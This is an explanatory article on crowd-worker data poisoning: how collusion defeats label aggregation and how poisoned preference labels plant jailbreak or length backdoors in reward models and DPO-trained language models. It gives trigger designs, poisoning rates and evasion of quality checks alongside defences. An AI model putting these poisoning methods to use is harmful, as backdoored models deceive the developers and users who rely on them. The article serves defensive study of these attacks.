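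Nobody seems to have measured how common deliberate poisoning by crowd workers is. Tahmasebian and colleagues tested datasets in which 10% to 60% of the workers were malicious, but they chose that range to stress the software, not as an estimate. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring. Investigators found the spam at Scale AI because it was crude, and a worker who falsified five labels out of 235 would have left them nothing to notice.

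Gold questions and agreement checks pay for themselves by catching carelessness, even if there is no saboteur. But carelessness also makes sabotage harder to spot. If each of 50,000 pictures gets a label from one worker, and workers are 90% accurate, the set contains 5,000 honest mistakes. If a saboteur planted another 1,500, they would be less than a quarter of all the wrong labels.

One useful difference is that the planted mistakes all point the same way. A careless worker confuses trucks with cars or ships with planes, while the haulier's accomplice labels green trucks as deer. Six mistakes would hardly show in an overall score based on 235 answers, but a worker who is normally 90% accurate has only about a 0.05% chance of getting at least six of 12 green trucks wrong by luck. To notice this, the requester has to know the right answers for those 12 pictures and think of grouping them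 by colour. Searching many groups also turns up coincidences. With 1,000 honest workers and 20 groups of 12 pictures each, about 11 groups would contain at least six mistakes by chance. An honest worker who misread the instructions could also produce such a group, so it makes sense to have someone else relabel that worker's green trucks before accusing anybody.

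## Can combining several workers' labels defeat workers who collude?

Many requesters pay several workers to label every item, not just those in suspicious batches, and then combine the answers into a single label. Researchers call this label aggregation. The simplest method is majority vote.

Suppose the toll operator has five workers label each photograph "truck" or "deer", and each worker is right 80% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong on only 5.8% of photographs. But if two of the five collude to give the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three honest workers are right. That happens 51.2% of the time (0.8³), so the error rate rises to 48.8%.

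To do this, the colluders have to be assigned the same photograph. If 10% of a large pool of workers collude and the platform assigns tasks at random, 8.1% of photographs get two or more colluders.

| Colluders among the five | Share of photographs | Majority vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 5.8% |
| One | 32.8% | 18.1% |
| Two | 7.3% | 48.8% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 100% |

Majority vote is wrong on 13.8% of the photographs that the colluders lie about. Buying eleven labels per photograph instead of five would bring this back to 5.8%. Even with five, majority vote gives respectable protection for such a crude method. An attacker who wanted 1,500 particular labels, as many as in the label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam reran, would get only about 200 in a two-way task like this one, and honest mistakes would have produced nearly 90 of those anyway.

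This protection depends mostly on assigning tasks at random. If workers can choose their own tasks, three colluding accounts can choose the same photographs and win every vote on them. The 10% is a share of accounts, and one person may hold many accounts.

### Votes that are not independent

Ibrahim and colleagues note that majority vote treats all workers as equally reliable and statistically independent. When workers are independent, adding more of them greatly reduces error. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, the error falls exponentially as the crowd grows.

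When it fails, extra workers soon stop helping. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of correct votes varies by chance:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N equally accurate voters are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between them, from 0 for independent voters to 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. If ρ is 0.4, five voters are worth 1.9 independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise that above 2.5.

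Correlation this high can arise without collusion. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI models was worth between 2.0 and 2.4 independent judges, because the models made the same mistakes. Workers who paste their tasks into the same few chatbots would presumably make the same mistakes too. Honest workers may also mislabel the same foggy photograph. A defender who treats every suspicious agreement as collusion will therefore accuse many workers who did not collude.

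### Weighting workers by their reliability

Majority vote counts a careless worker's label as much as a careful worker's. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979 and still a standard method, estimates how reliable each worker is, without needing any known correct answers, and weights the votes accordingly.

The model describes each worker by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true category. One worker's matrix might show that they label 90% of trucks correctly but only 70% of deer. The requester's software then alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the matrices:

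1. It takes the majority vote on each photograph as a first guess at the label.
2. It treats these guesses as the truth and counts each worker's mistakes to fill in their matrix.
3. It works out each label again, using the matrices to weight the answers.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For step 3, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the usual rule. The probability that a photograph shows a truck is proportional to the overall share of trucks, multiplied by each worker's probability of giving the answer they gave if it were a truck. If trucks and deer are equally common, and one worker who is 95% accurate says "truck" while two who are 60% accurate say "deer", the workers' probabilities multiply to 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for "truck" and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for "deer". The probability that the photograph shows a truck is therefore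 0.152/0.170, or 89%, even though a majority vote would choose "deer".

Dawid–Skene works well if there are enough labels per item. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) compared it with majority vote on four real datasets. In one, 164 workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. With five labels per item, Dawid–Skene was right on 89.9% of items and majority vote on 84.5%. With two labels, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than majority vote, at 75.7% against 76.9%. Some of the busiest workers in that dataset were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, and busy workers pull the result towards their own answers. When Ueda and colleagues gave less weight to busy workers' answers, accuracy with two labels rose to 79.8%.

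Dawid–Skene can cope with a worker who lies alone. If a worker always gives the wrong answer, their confusion matrix shows it, and the software can treat their "deer" as evidence for "truck". In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points when some workers were adversarial, and by only 3.0 to 3.5 when none were. But the simulated workers all voted independently, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles collusion.

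### How collusion breaks the weights

Dawid–Skene assumes conditional independence, meaning that once you know what a photograph shows, one worker's mistake doesn't help you predict another's. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that a weighted majority vote with accurate weights is the best possible rule when this assumption holds, and proves that the vote is not the best rule in two cases where the assumption fails.

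Collusion violates conditional independence. Suppose three honest workers, each 80% accurate, label a large set of photographs, half of which show trucks. A fourth person has two accounts, tosses a coin for each photograph and enters the same result from both accounts. Majority vote gets 75% of the labels right. Dawid–Skene, starting from that majority vote, gets 50% right.

Two workers who label independently could always agree only if both were always right or always wrong. The software therefore gives the two colluding accounts perfect confusion matrices and treats the three honest workers' labels as guesses.

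Colluders who label carefully can do more damage. Suppose two accomplices of the haulier label most photographs carefully enough to reach an estimated accuracy of 95%, then both call a green truck a deer. Even if all three honest workers say "truck", the rule in step 3 gives "deer" a probability of 85%. Under majority vote the accomplices would have lost whenever all three honest workers were right, about half the time, but under Dawid–Skene they always win because their accurate labels on other photographs give their votes more weight.

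One remedy is to tie the estimates to answers the requester trusts. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, fixes the labels of a trusted subset and uses each worker's mistakes on it as the starting point for their confusion matrix. This should expose the coin-tosser. Like gold questions, it does little against the accomplices unless the trusted photographs include green trucks. The starting point also matters because the alternating procedure can settle on a fit that is not the best one, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes.

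### An attack on numerical answers

In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested the same weakness on tasks where workers give a number instead of choosing a category. They attacked two methods, CRH and GTM, that also alternate between estimating the answers and scoring the workers. Both give more weight to workers whose numbers are usually close to the combined result.

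They used three datasets:

- **Synthetic:** 500 simulated workers who gave 50,000 values for 4,000 items.
- **Emotion:** 38 people who scored the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten scores per text.
- **Weather:** 152 sources of temperature forecasts for 88 US cities, with almost 937,000 values.

Fang and colleagues added fake workers who were a minority on every targeted item and submitted values within the range of the honest ones. They measured the damage as the average squared distance between the combined values before and after the attack. On the Emotion data, with fake workers making up 10% of the crowd, this was 93.69 under CRH, and its square root gives a typical shift of nearly 10 points on a 200-point scale. The attack used four fake workers alongside 38 real ones, and each targeted text received one fake score and ten honest ones.

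When fake workers made up 20% of the crowd, they received higher weights than the real workers. They agreed with the majority on items where they were unlikely to change the result, which gave their labels more influence on the other items. A requester who sorted workers by weight would have trusted the fake workers more than the real ones.

This experiment is close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the aggregation method and saw every honest answer. Workers on a labelling platform don't normally see each other's answers. In a second version, the attacker saw only some of the honest answers. The attack then did less damage, but still usually more than simpler attacks did.

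Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first, a median of weighted averages, sorts the answers to an item from lowest to highest and splits them into four or five groups. It then takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of these averages, so a few extreme answers affect only the groups at the ends. The second defence measures how much the combined values would change without each worker, then removes the most influential workers.

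Both defences reduced the damage, and removal did so more. However, the removal method had an unfair advantage, because the researchers told it how many fake workers there were. A real requester would have to guess. If the guess is too low, some attackers stay, and if it is too high, the requester throws out honest people, quite possibly the experts who disagree with a mistaken majority. The median needs no such number but is weaker against large groups. With 30% fake workers, an error of 14.57 remained on the Weather data, a typical shift of 3.8 degrees. (The 93.69 on the Emotion data is in different units, so the two figures can't be compared.)

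### When reliable workers are a minority

Some researchers have instead designed methods that allow for collusion and tried to prove how much collusion those methods can withstand. The boldest result is in Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar's *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016). In their setting, workers rate items such as written answers, and the requester wants to keep the best ones. Reliable workers may be a minority, and everyone else may collude, knowing exactly how the reliable workers behave.

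The method assumes that reliable workers broadly agree about which items are good, so their ratings should form one large cluster. If at least a fifth of the workers are reliable, at most five separate clusters can be that large. The requester can then rate a few items itself and keep the cluster that best matches its own ratings. In a big project two workers rarely rate the same item, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings from patterns that many workers share.

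The requester must rate items itself if reliable workers are in the minority. Colluders could form a group that rates exactly as the honest group does, but with the items shuffled. Both groups would be equally consistent, so only an outside judgement could show which was honest.

The theorem uses three quantities: α is the share of workers who are reliable, β is the share of items the requester wants to keep, and ε is the loss of quality it will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. It promises that, with a probability of at least 99%, the average quality of the chosen items will be within ε of the best possible selection. The price is of this order:

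ratings per worker ≈ 1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

ratings by the requester ≈ log(1/(αβε)) / (β ε²)

Neither number grows with the size of the dataset, but the number for workers is very large. The formulas leave out constant factors. If those factors were 1, half the workers were reliable, and the requester wanted the better half of the items with a loss of at most 0.1, each worker would have to rate 160,000 items and the requester about 740. The average crowd worker gives a few hundred answers at most. Steinhardt and colleagues think that the number for workers can probably come down, but that the number for the requester is already close to the minimum.

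The promise also concerns the average quality of the selected answers. If every answer is either good or bad, a loss of 0.01 in a selection of 10,000 allows 100 more bad answers than the best selection would contain. That would be enough for the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. Cutting the loss to 0.001 would allow only ten more, but according to the formulas, the requester would have to do more than 100 times as much work and each worker 10,000 times as much.

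### Looking for workers who agree too often

Other methods look at how often each pair of workers agrees. In a two-way task, define a worker's skill as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If two workers make independent mistakes, then

2 × (share of items on which they agree) − 1 = skill of the first × skill of the second

On items with two possible labels, a worker's skill can be defined as twice their accuracy minus 1, so two workers who are each 80% accurate both have a skill of 0.6. If they work independently, they agree on 68% of items, and 2 × 0.68 − 1 is 0.36, the product of their skills. Three workers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown skills. A requester can therefore work out each worker's skill without knowing any right answers, provided the workers are independent and better than guessing.

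The equation fails for two colluders, because they agree more often than their skills imply. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, use this to find the honest workers. An honest worker in their model has the same chance of error on every item, so the equation holds between that worker and everyone else, including the colluders. Their algorithm looks for a group that contains more than half of all workers and in which each member fits the equation with everyone else.

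The theorem requires at least n/2 + 2 honest workers among n, so 52 in a crowd of 100. The others may do anything, including collude perfectly. It is not enough for exactly half the workers to be honest, because the same agreement rates can then fit two explanations, each with a different half being honest.

In return, the theorem guarantees that the estimated error rates approach the true ones as the requester measures agreement more precisely. They may approach very slowly, because the bound on their error is a constant times the fourth root of the error in the measured agreement. With 100 workers and 1,000 items shared by every pair, the requester can be 95% sure that every measured agreement rate is within about 8 percentage points of the true one. The fourth root of 0.08 is 0.53, so if the constant were 1, the theorem would guarantee each worker's error rate only to within 53 percentage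 points. That is useless, because an honest worker's error rate must lie between 0 and 50% anyway. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a dataset of realistic size, but the algorithm may do much better in practice, and it did beat existing methods in the paper's tests with adversaries.

The assumption that honest workers err independently is also strong. A real worker is more likely to err on a foggy photograph than on a clear one. Honest workers who struggle with the same photographs will therefore agree more often than independent workers would, as colluders do.

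### When workers share few tasks

Kleindessner and Awasthi's analysis fits best when every worker labels every item, which hardly any requester can afford. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) addresses the more common case where many pairs of workers have no items in common.

The products of skills for all pairs of workers form a table with a row and a column for each worker. Among honest workers, every row is a multiple of every other row, so that part of the table is a rank-one matrix. Many cells are empty because the two workers never labelled the same item, and the cells that involve colluders may contain any value.

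The algorithm starts with a guess at everyone's skill. It then estimates each worker's skill several times, by dividing each filled cell in the worker's row by the partner's current estimated skill. It discards the F highest and F lowest of these estimates, averages the rest and repeats. F is the largest number of colluders that any worker may have among their partners.

Ma and Olshevsky prove that, given accurate agreement rates, this recovers the skills of all the honest workers exactly when the network of shared tasks is well enough connected. For any two non-overlapping groups of workers in the network, at least one group must contain a worker with 2F + 1 or more links outside that group. If the network doesn't meet this condition, some placement of the colluders defeats the algorithm.

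However, the requester has to arrange the overlap and choose F. Even with random assignment, the share of colluders that the theorem covers shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. For n workers it shrinks as 1/(2 log log n), which is so slow that the share is still about 16% for 10 billion workers. The formula describes very large crowds, so 16% is only a rough guide for a crowd of a few hundred.

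The tests were more encouraging than the theorem. Ma and Olshevsky added simulated colluders to 17 public datasets, and their method made the fewest mistakes on 16 of them. On the remaining dataset, the ordinary workers seemed unreliable even before colluders were added. On several large datasets, the method still worked when about half the workers were corrupt, which no other method did. Other methods did better on some datasets without added colluders, so a requester who faces only careless workers may lose a little accuracy by using this one.

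### A method without a theorem

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) allows an honest worker's accuracy to vary by category, giving each honest worker a full confusion matrix as Dawid and Skene did. The agreement rates (second-order moments) of honest workers still follow a pattern, though a more complicated one. The method separates workers into two groups by whether they fit this pattern. To decide which group is honest, the requester must either know one worker it can trust or assume that most workers are honest.

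With one trusted worker, the method could in principle work even if most workers collude. The number of honest workers must exceed the square of the number of categories, which means at least five for two categories, such as trucks and deer, and at least 101 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The colluders must also act without seeing the honest workers' answers. Traganitis and Giannakis prove no theorem about how well the method performs and leave that analysis to future work.

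Their simulations come closest to the case that matters for poisoning. Sixty workers each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items in three categories, and 30% of the workers colluded. Some colluders gave the true label on every item they did not attack, while others made ordinary mistakes on those items to look honest. The method found these imitators accurately when they gave the same wrong answer on a large share of the items, but when they attacked only a small share, it put all 60 workers into one group and detected no colluders.

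In tests on six real datasets, simulated colluders attacked 50% or 90% of the items. The method outperformed competing methods in most of these tests, but the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who wants to corrupt 3% of a dataset.

### Newer work

In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) study how to combine experts' answers to a single question when the requester has no record of their earlier answers. If at most k of the experts are adversaries, the requester drops the k highest and k lowest answers and averages the rest. They prove that this is the best possible rule for one common measure of error if the share of adversaries is small enough and the honest experts are equally accurate. The damage depends on the adversaries' share of the experts, not their number.

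For a yes-or-no label, however, trimming does not change which answer wins. Dropping one vote from each side turns a three-to-two majority into a two-to-one majority. Trimming changes only how confident the requester should be in the result, so it is more useful for scores than for labels. Guo and Kong also found that a small group of adversaries could still do serious damage when the experts and answers were allowed to be more varied.

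Two studies of scientific peer review, where reviewers may collude to favour each other's papers, suggest that finding colluders directly is no easier. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) points out that checking every possible group is infeasible, since even 100 reviewers can form about 10³⁰ groups. It therefore first clusters reviewers by shared interests and institutions, then tests each cluster. Crowd workers leave fewer such clues, though a platform may know which accounts share a device or bank account.

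*CABAL* (2026) simulated 140 reviewers, of whom 18 or 47 colluded when they bid for papers to review. Detectors that used all the positive bids often flagged reviewers who only shared a field of expertise. Detectors that used only the strongest bids were more precise but found only a few of the colluders. A labelling platform would probably face the same trade-off between accusing honest workers with similar habits and missing most of the colluders.

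### A few chosen items

All these methods protect a dataset's average accuracy better than they protect a few chosen items. If two workers both lie about the same one in every 45 photographs and are each 90% accurate on the rest, they agree on 82.4% of all photographs. Two independent workers with the same overall accuracy, 88%, would agree on 78.9%.

The operator needs about 1,090 photographs labelled by both workers to catch 90% of such pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. A crowd of 1,000 workers contains almost 500,000 pairs, so that error rate would flag about 25,000 honest pairs. Methods that pool evidence from many pairs need less from each one, especially if the ring is large, but a ring of two or three accounts provides few colluding pairs to pool.

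In most projects, workers share far fewer tasks than that. If 1,000 workers label 10,000 photographs, with five labels per photograph, the average pair of workers has 0.2 photographs in common. If 20 workers do the same job, the average pair has more than 500 in common. A small, stable team is therefore much easier to check than an anonymous crowd, but each member also labels a quarter of the photographs.

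Overlap also costs money, since five labels per photograph cost five times as much as one. *Minority Reports* (2025) studies how a platform can cancel repeat labels that are probably redundant before workers complete them. Cancelling them makes sense if workers make only honest mistakes, but each cancelled label is one fewer check on collusion.

A cheaper option, as with gold questions, is to concentrate on the likely targets. If 200 of the 10,000 photographs show green trucks, a trusted employee can relabel all of them in under two hours, at thirty seconds each, and the operator can use those labels instead of the crowd's. This protects only the targets the operator has thought of.

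## What changes when the labels are preferences that train a language model?

A trusted employee can relabel the green trucks because the photographs show what is in them. Preference labels often can't be checked this way. One honest rater may prefer a brief answer and another a thorough one, and the developer can't show that either is wrong.

### From votes to scores

Developers usually base a reward model on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by who beats whom. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

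P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as a's lead grows.

Suppose 100 raters compare answers a and b, and 70 prefer a. The reward difference that fits this vote is ln(70/30), or 0.85. If a saboteur flips ten of those 70 votes, the count becomes 60 to 40 and the difference falls by about half, to ln(60/40), or 0.41. Flipping twenty would make the count 50 to 50 and reduce the difference to zero.

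In practice, many comparisons get a single vote, and the reward model learns from patterns across thousands of them. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label pulls the score difference in its own direction, with a force of 1 minus the probability that the reward model currently gives that label. At a difference of 0.85, the 70 majority votes pull with a force of 0.3 each and the other 30 with 0.7 each. Both sides total 21, so the difference doesn't change. When the reward model gives an answer a 99% chance of being preferred, one flipped label pulls as hard as 99 honest ones.

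Randomly scattered wrong labels shrink the differences between answers' scores, but the better answer still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Someone planting a backdoor flips only the labels on comparisons that contain the trigger. Hardly any honest labels contradict the flipped ones there, so a small number of flips can reverse the scores.

### Honest raters disagree

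Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the people who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

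Disagreement among honest raters makes a dishonest rater much harder to notice. Suppose a second person rates some of each rater's comparisons, and honest pairs agree 73% of the time. A rater who flips one label in 20 lowers the agreement only to 70.7%. The developer would need about 3,300 double-rated comparisons per rater to catch 90% of such raters while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. If honest raters agreed 95% of the time, 270 would be enough.

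Gold questions still work for comparisons with an obvious winner, such as a correct sum against a wrong one, but a saboteur can lie about comparisons that have no answer key.

### A jailbreak planted by raters

In the best-known experiment on this kind of poisoning, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated raters who want a chatbot to obey harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appears. They used Bai and colleagues' public dataset, in which whoever wrote a request also chose the less harmful of two answers. In a random share of the roughly 42,500 comparisons, they added the trigger to the request and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one.

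They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, based on Llama 2, an open model from 2023. A reward model counted as correct on a pair of test answers if it scored the safe one higher.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Right without the trigger (7B / 13B) | Right with the trigger (7B / 13B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% / 76.6% | 73.3% / 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% / 75.0% | 42.5% / 45.1% |
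| 3% | 74.1% / 76.4% | 38.2% / 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% / 77.0% | 28.2% / 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% / 75.2% | 27.2% / 28.4% |

With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 comparisons, the reward models' accuracy averaged about 75% without the trigger and 44% with it. Since 44% is slightly worse than guessing, the trigger mostly made their judgements unreliable rather than reversing them. Reversing every judgement would have lowered accuracy to about 25%, and the reward models came close to that when 5% of the data was poisoned.

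As the middle column shows, even with a tenth of the data poisoned, the reward models did as well on ordinary comparisons as the clean ones, so testing them on such comparisons would not have revealed the poison. A filter for harmful content would not have found it either, because developers collect harmful requests on purpose, to teach the model to refuse them. A defender also can't rely on searching for one suspicious string, because six other triggers worked about as well, including one that was a single token long.

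### Getting from the reward model to the chatbot

A poisoned reward model can harm users only after it has trained a language model, and this step proved difficult for the attacker. Rando and Tramèr used each reward model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They then gave the chatbots 224 test requests, with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to score the answers.

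For both sizes of chatbot, the backdoor usually required poisoning at least 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough if the researchers ran the reinforcement learning twice over the data, or if all the poisoned requests were about murder, though that narrower backdoor worked poorly on other harmful topics.

One reason for the resistance is that raters cannot choose what the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning. A chatbot that starts out refusing must produce some harmful answers before the reward model can reinforce them. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates bad labels because it already has to handle honest disagreement among raters. Once the backdoor was established, it worked on kinds of requests that were not in the poisoned data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not produce a backdoor that generalized this way.

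Rando and Tramèr call the 5% rate possibly impractical for a real attacker. That depends on whether the attacker needs 5% of the data or about 2,100 comparisons, whatever the size of the dataset. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the dataset stayed the same size throughout. They lean towards the percentage being what matters. Two training passes over data that was 3% poisoned showed the chatbot more poisoned requests than one pass at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. But repeating old examples is not the same as adding new ones, and in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than the percentage. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by holding the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while adding clean data.

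The attack also depended on the developer not checking the labels for quality and reusing the raters' own requests in reinforcement learning. If the developer takes the requests for that stage from elsewhere, the trigger never appears there, so the chatbot is never rewarded for responding to it. Rando and Tramèr did not test this defence, but it looks easy to try.

### Attacks that only flip labels

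Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an attacker who cannot write requests but can choose existing comparisons and flip their labels. The attacker aimed to make the language model write longer answers, which cost more to produce, without weakening its safety training. The attack worked, and a second version lengthened answers only when the question contained a chosen word. Since that word already occurs in ordinary questions, a search for inserted text would find nothing. However, the attacker could choose from the whole dataset, as in the label-only attack on pictures, which a single rater cannot do.

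*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of attack on more than 20 language models. One made models mention a particular entity, such as a brand. The other made their answers worse in some respect, such as helpfulness, when a trigger appeared. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoning rate, which makes it harder to defend a model by cleaning its dataset. Cutting the poisoned share from 5% to 0.5% would weaken the effect only about as much as cutting it from 0.5% to 0.05%.

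### Training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the older method, the developer rewards high-scoring answers but subtracts a penalty, with weight β, when the language model drifts from its original behaviour. The ideal outcome of that trade-off satisfies

r_a − r_b = β × [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))]

where π(a) is the probability that the trained model writes answer a, and π₀(a) is the same probability before this training. DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the scores, then adjusts the language model directly until it fits the raters' choices.

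The formula shows how strongly training can magnify a few votes. With β at 0.1, a common setting, training to the theoretical optimum on a 70–30 vote would multiply the odds of answer a over answer b by about 4,800. If ten votes are flipped, making the split 60–40, the factor falls to about 58. Real training stops well short of this optimum. The older method has the same optimum, so the magnification is no reason to prefer either method.

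DPO trains on the answers in the dataset, including harmful ones, so the language model does not have to come up with a harmful answer on its own first, which was the attacker's main obstacle in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, planted a backdoor that produced harmful answers by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data, a tenth of what Rando and Tramèr had needed. They got that low by picking the most influential comparisons to poison, so an ordinary rater would probably need to poison more.

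*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* covers both training methods and shows mathematically that an attacker can often achieve the same result as a published attack with fewer flipped labels. A developer who uses DPO can still train a reward model on the same data just to check the labels.

### Fifty thousand people

Most of these experiments assume an attacker controls some percentage of the data but don't establish how many people that would take. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, indicates the size of a real feedback workforce. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges with its models.

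That is about 2,660 exchanges each. If every exchange had produced one comparison, one average contributor could have supplied all 2,100 poisoned comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, but supplying 5% of the total would have taken about 2,500. The attack could therefore need one person or thousands, depending on whether it requires a certain number of poisoned comparisons or a certain share of the data, which is still unknown. However, an exchange is not the same as a comparison, and some of these exchanges came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its faults. Developers also divide the work into projects, and in a project with 20 raters, the average rater supplies 5% of that project's data.

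The report disclosed these figures because of a gap in monitoring. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, a setting intended only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging for all traffic from the feedback platforms.

The danger in this incident was that a contractor might get forbidden help from a model, not that one might poison it with false labels. Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long commentary on the document, mentions corrupted training data. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

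Outside vendors vetted the workers, and Anthropic thinks that before April 2026 a person planning a biological attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. Someone who wanted to poison the data would presumably have found it no harder to get hired. Most workers could hold open conversations instead of only rating fixed answers, so they could write their own requests, as Rando and Tramèr's attacker did. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

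The August report argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. According to thezvi, that category includes data poisoning. But the report also concedes that the filter gap makes other undiscovered problems of this kind more likely, which should lower confidence in any claim about what 50,000 raters did or did not do.

The later search was possible because the raw conversations still existed. A search for dangerous biology would not reveal dishonest ratings, but a developer who keeps the conversations, ratings and raters' identities together can also search for dishonest ratings later.

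### Separating the writer from the rater

In a footnote, Rando and Tramèr mention the simple safeguard of having one person write the request and another rank the answers. Bai and colleagues had not tried it, because one person per comparison gave good results.

Suppose 5% of the workers collude, each worker writes and ranks equal amounts, and honest raters pick the safe answer 90% of the time. If workers rank the answers to their own requests, every comparison with the trigger is poisoned, and these comparisons make up 5% of the dataset. If the platform instead assigns a random second person to rank the answers, colluders rank only one in 20 of those comparisons. The safe answer then wins 85.5% of the comparisons with the trigger. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead in reward score is 1.77, compared with 2.20 where there is no trigger. Most comparisons on the attackers' own requests therefore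 train the reward model to ignore the trigger.

This adds little work, since nobody has to rate anything twice. It fails if workers can choose which comparisons to rank, because accomplices could use the trigger to recognise which ones to take. It also helps less on a specialised project where the same five people write and rank everything.

Paying several people to rank each comparison costs more but gives more protection. With a dishonest writer and two honest raters, the majority picks the safe answer only if both honest raters do, which happens 81% of the time. But a majority vote discards information about how divided people are. If 60% of people like short answers, a vote of three raters makes it look like 65%, and larger panels exaggerate the preference further. Training on every vote separately avoids this distortion but includes the dishonest votes in the training data.

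### Models of raters, and losses that forgive

A developer can also estimate how reliable each rater is, much as Dawid and Skene did for ordinary labels. If η is the probability that a rater reports the preference that the scores predict, the formula becomes

P(rater says a) = η × P(a beats b) + (1 − η) × P(b beats a)

For a rater who clicks at random, η is 0.5 and the label has no influence. Raters who lie only when they see the trigger still get a high η, so their false labels get full weight. The method can also mistake a minority taste for unreliability. If most raters like cheerful answers, it will treat the few who prefer a plain tone as unreliable, and the reward model will learn less from them.

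A simpler version assumes the same small error rate for everybody, which weakens labels that contradict a confident reward model. Where the reward model is 99% sure, a flipped label normally produces a gradient of size 0.99 with respect to the difference in reward. If the formula allows for 5% wrong labels, the gradient drops to 0.15. This helps substantially against scattered sabotage but does little against a backdoor, because nearly all the labels on comparisons with the trigger agree with one another. The reward model learns the poisoned preference confidently, and the formula then weakens the few honest labels that contradict it.

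### Reward models from different raters

Defenders can also divide the raters into groups, train a reward model on each group's data, and compare the results. If one person supplied all the poisoned labels, only one of the reward models will have learned from them.

The developer can look for flipped labels without knowing the trigger, because the attacker's requests are already in the data. A reward model that has never seen the trigger ignores it. In Rando and Tramèr's tests, the clean 7-billion-weight model was right about 73% of the time with or without the trigger. Its choices would therefore differ from about 57 of 212 honest labels, but from about 155 of 212 flipped ones. Rando and Tramèr did not test this check, and the calculation assumes that the reward model is as accurate on one group's data as on the whole set.

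An attacker who also does honest work is harder to detect. If 212 of an attacker's 2,000 comparisons had flipped labels, a clean reward model would contradict about 640 of the 2,000, compared with about 540 if none were flipped. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a gap, but an honest rater with slightly unusual tastes easily could. As with the green trucks, the developer would have to find the right subset to look at.

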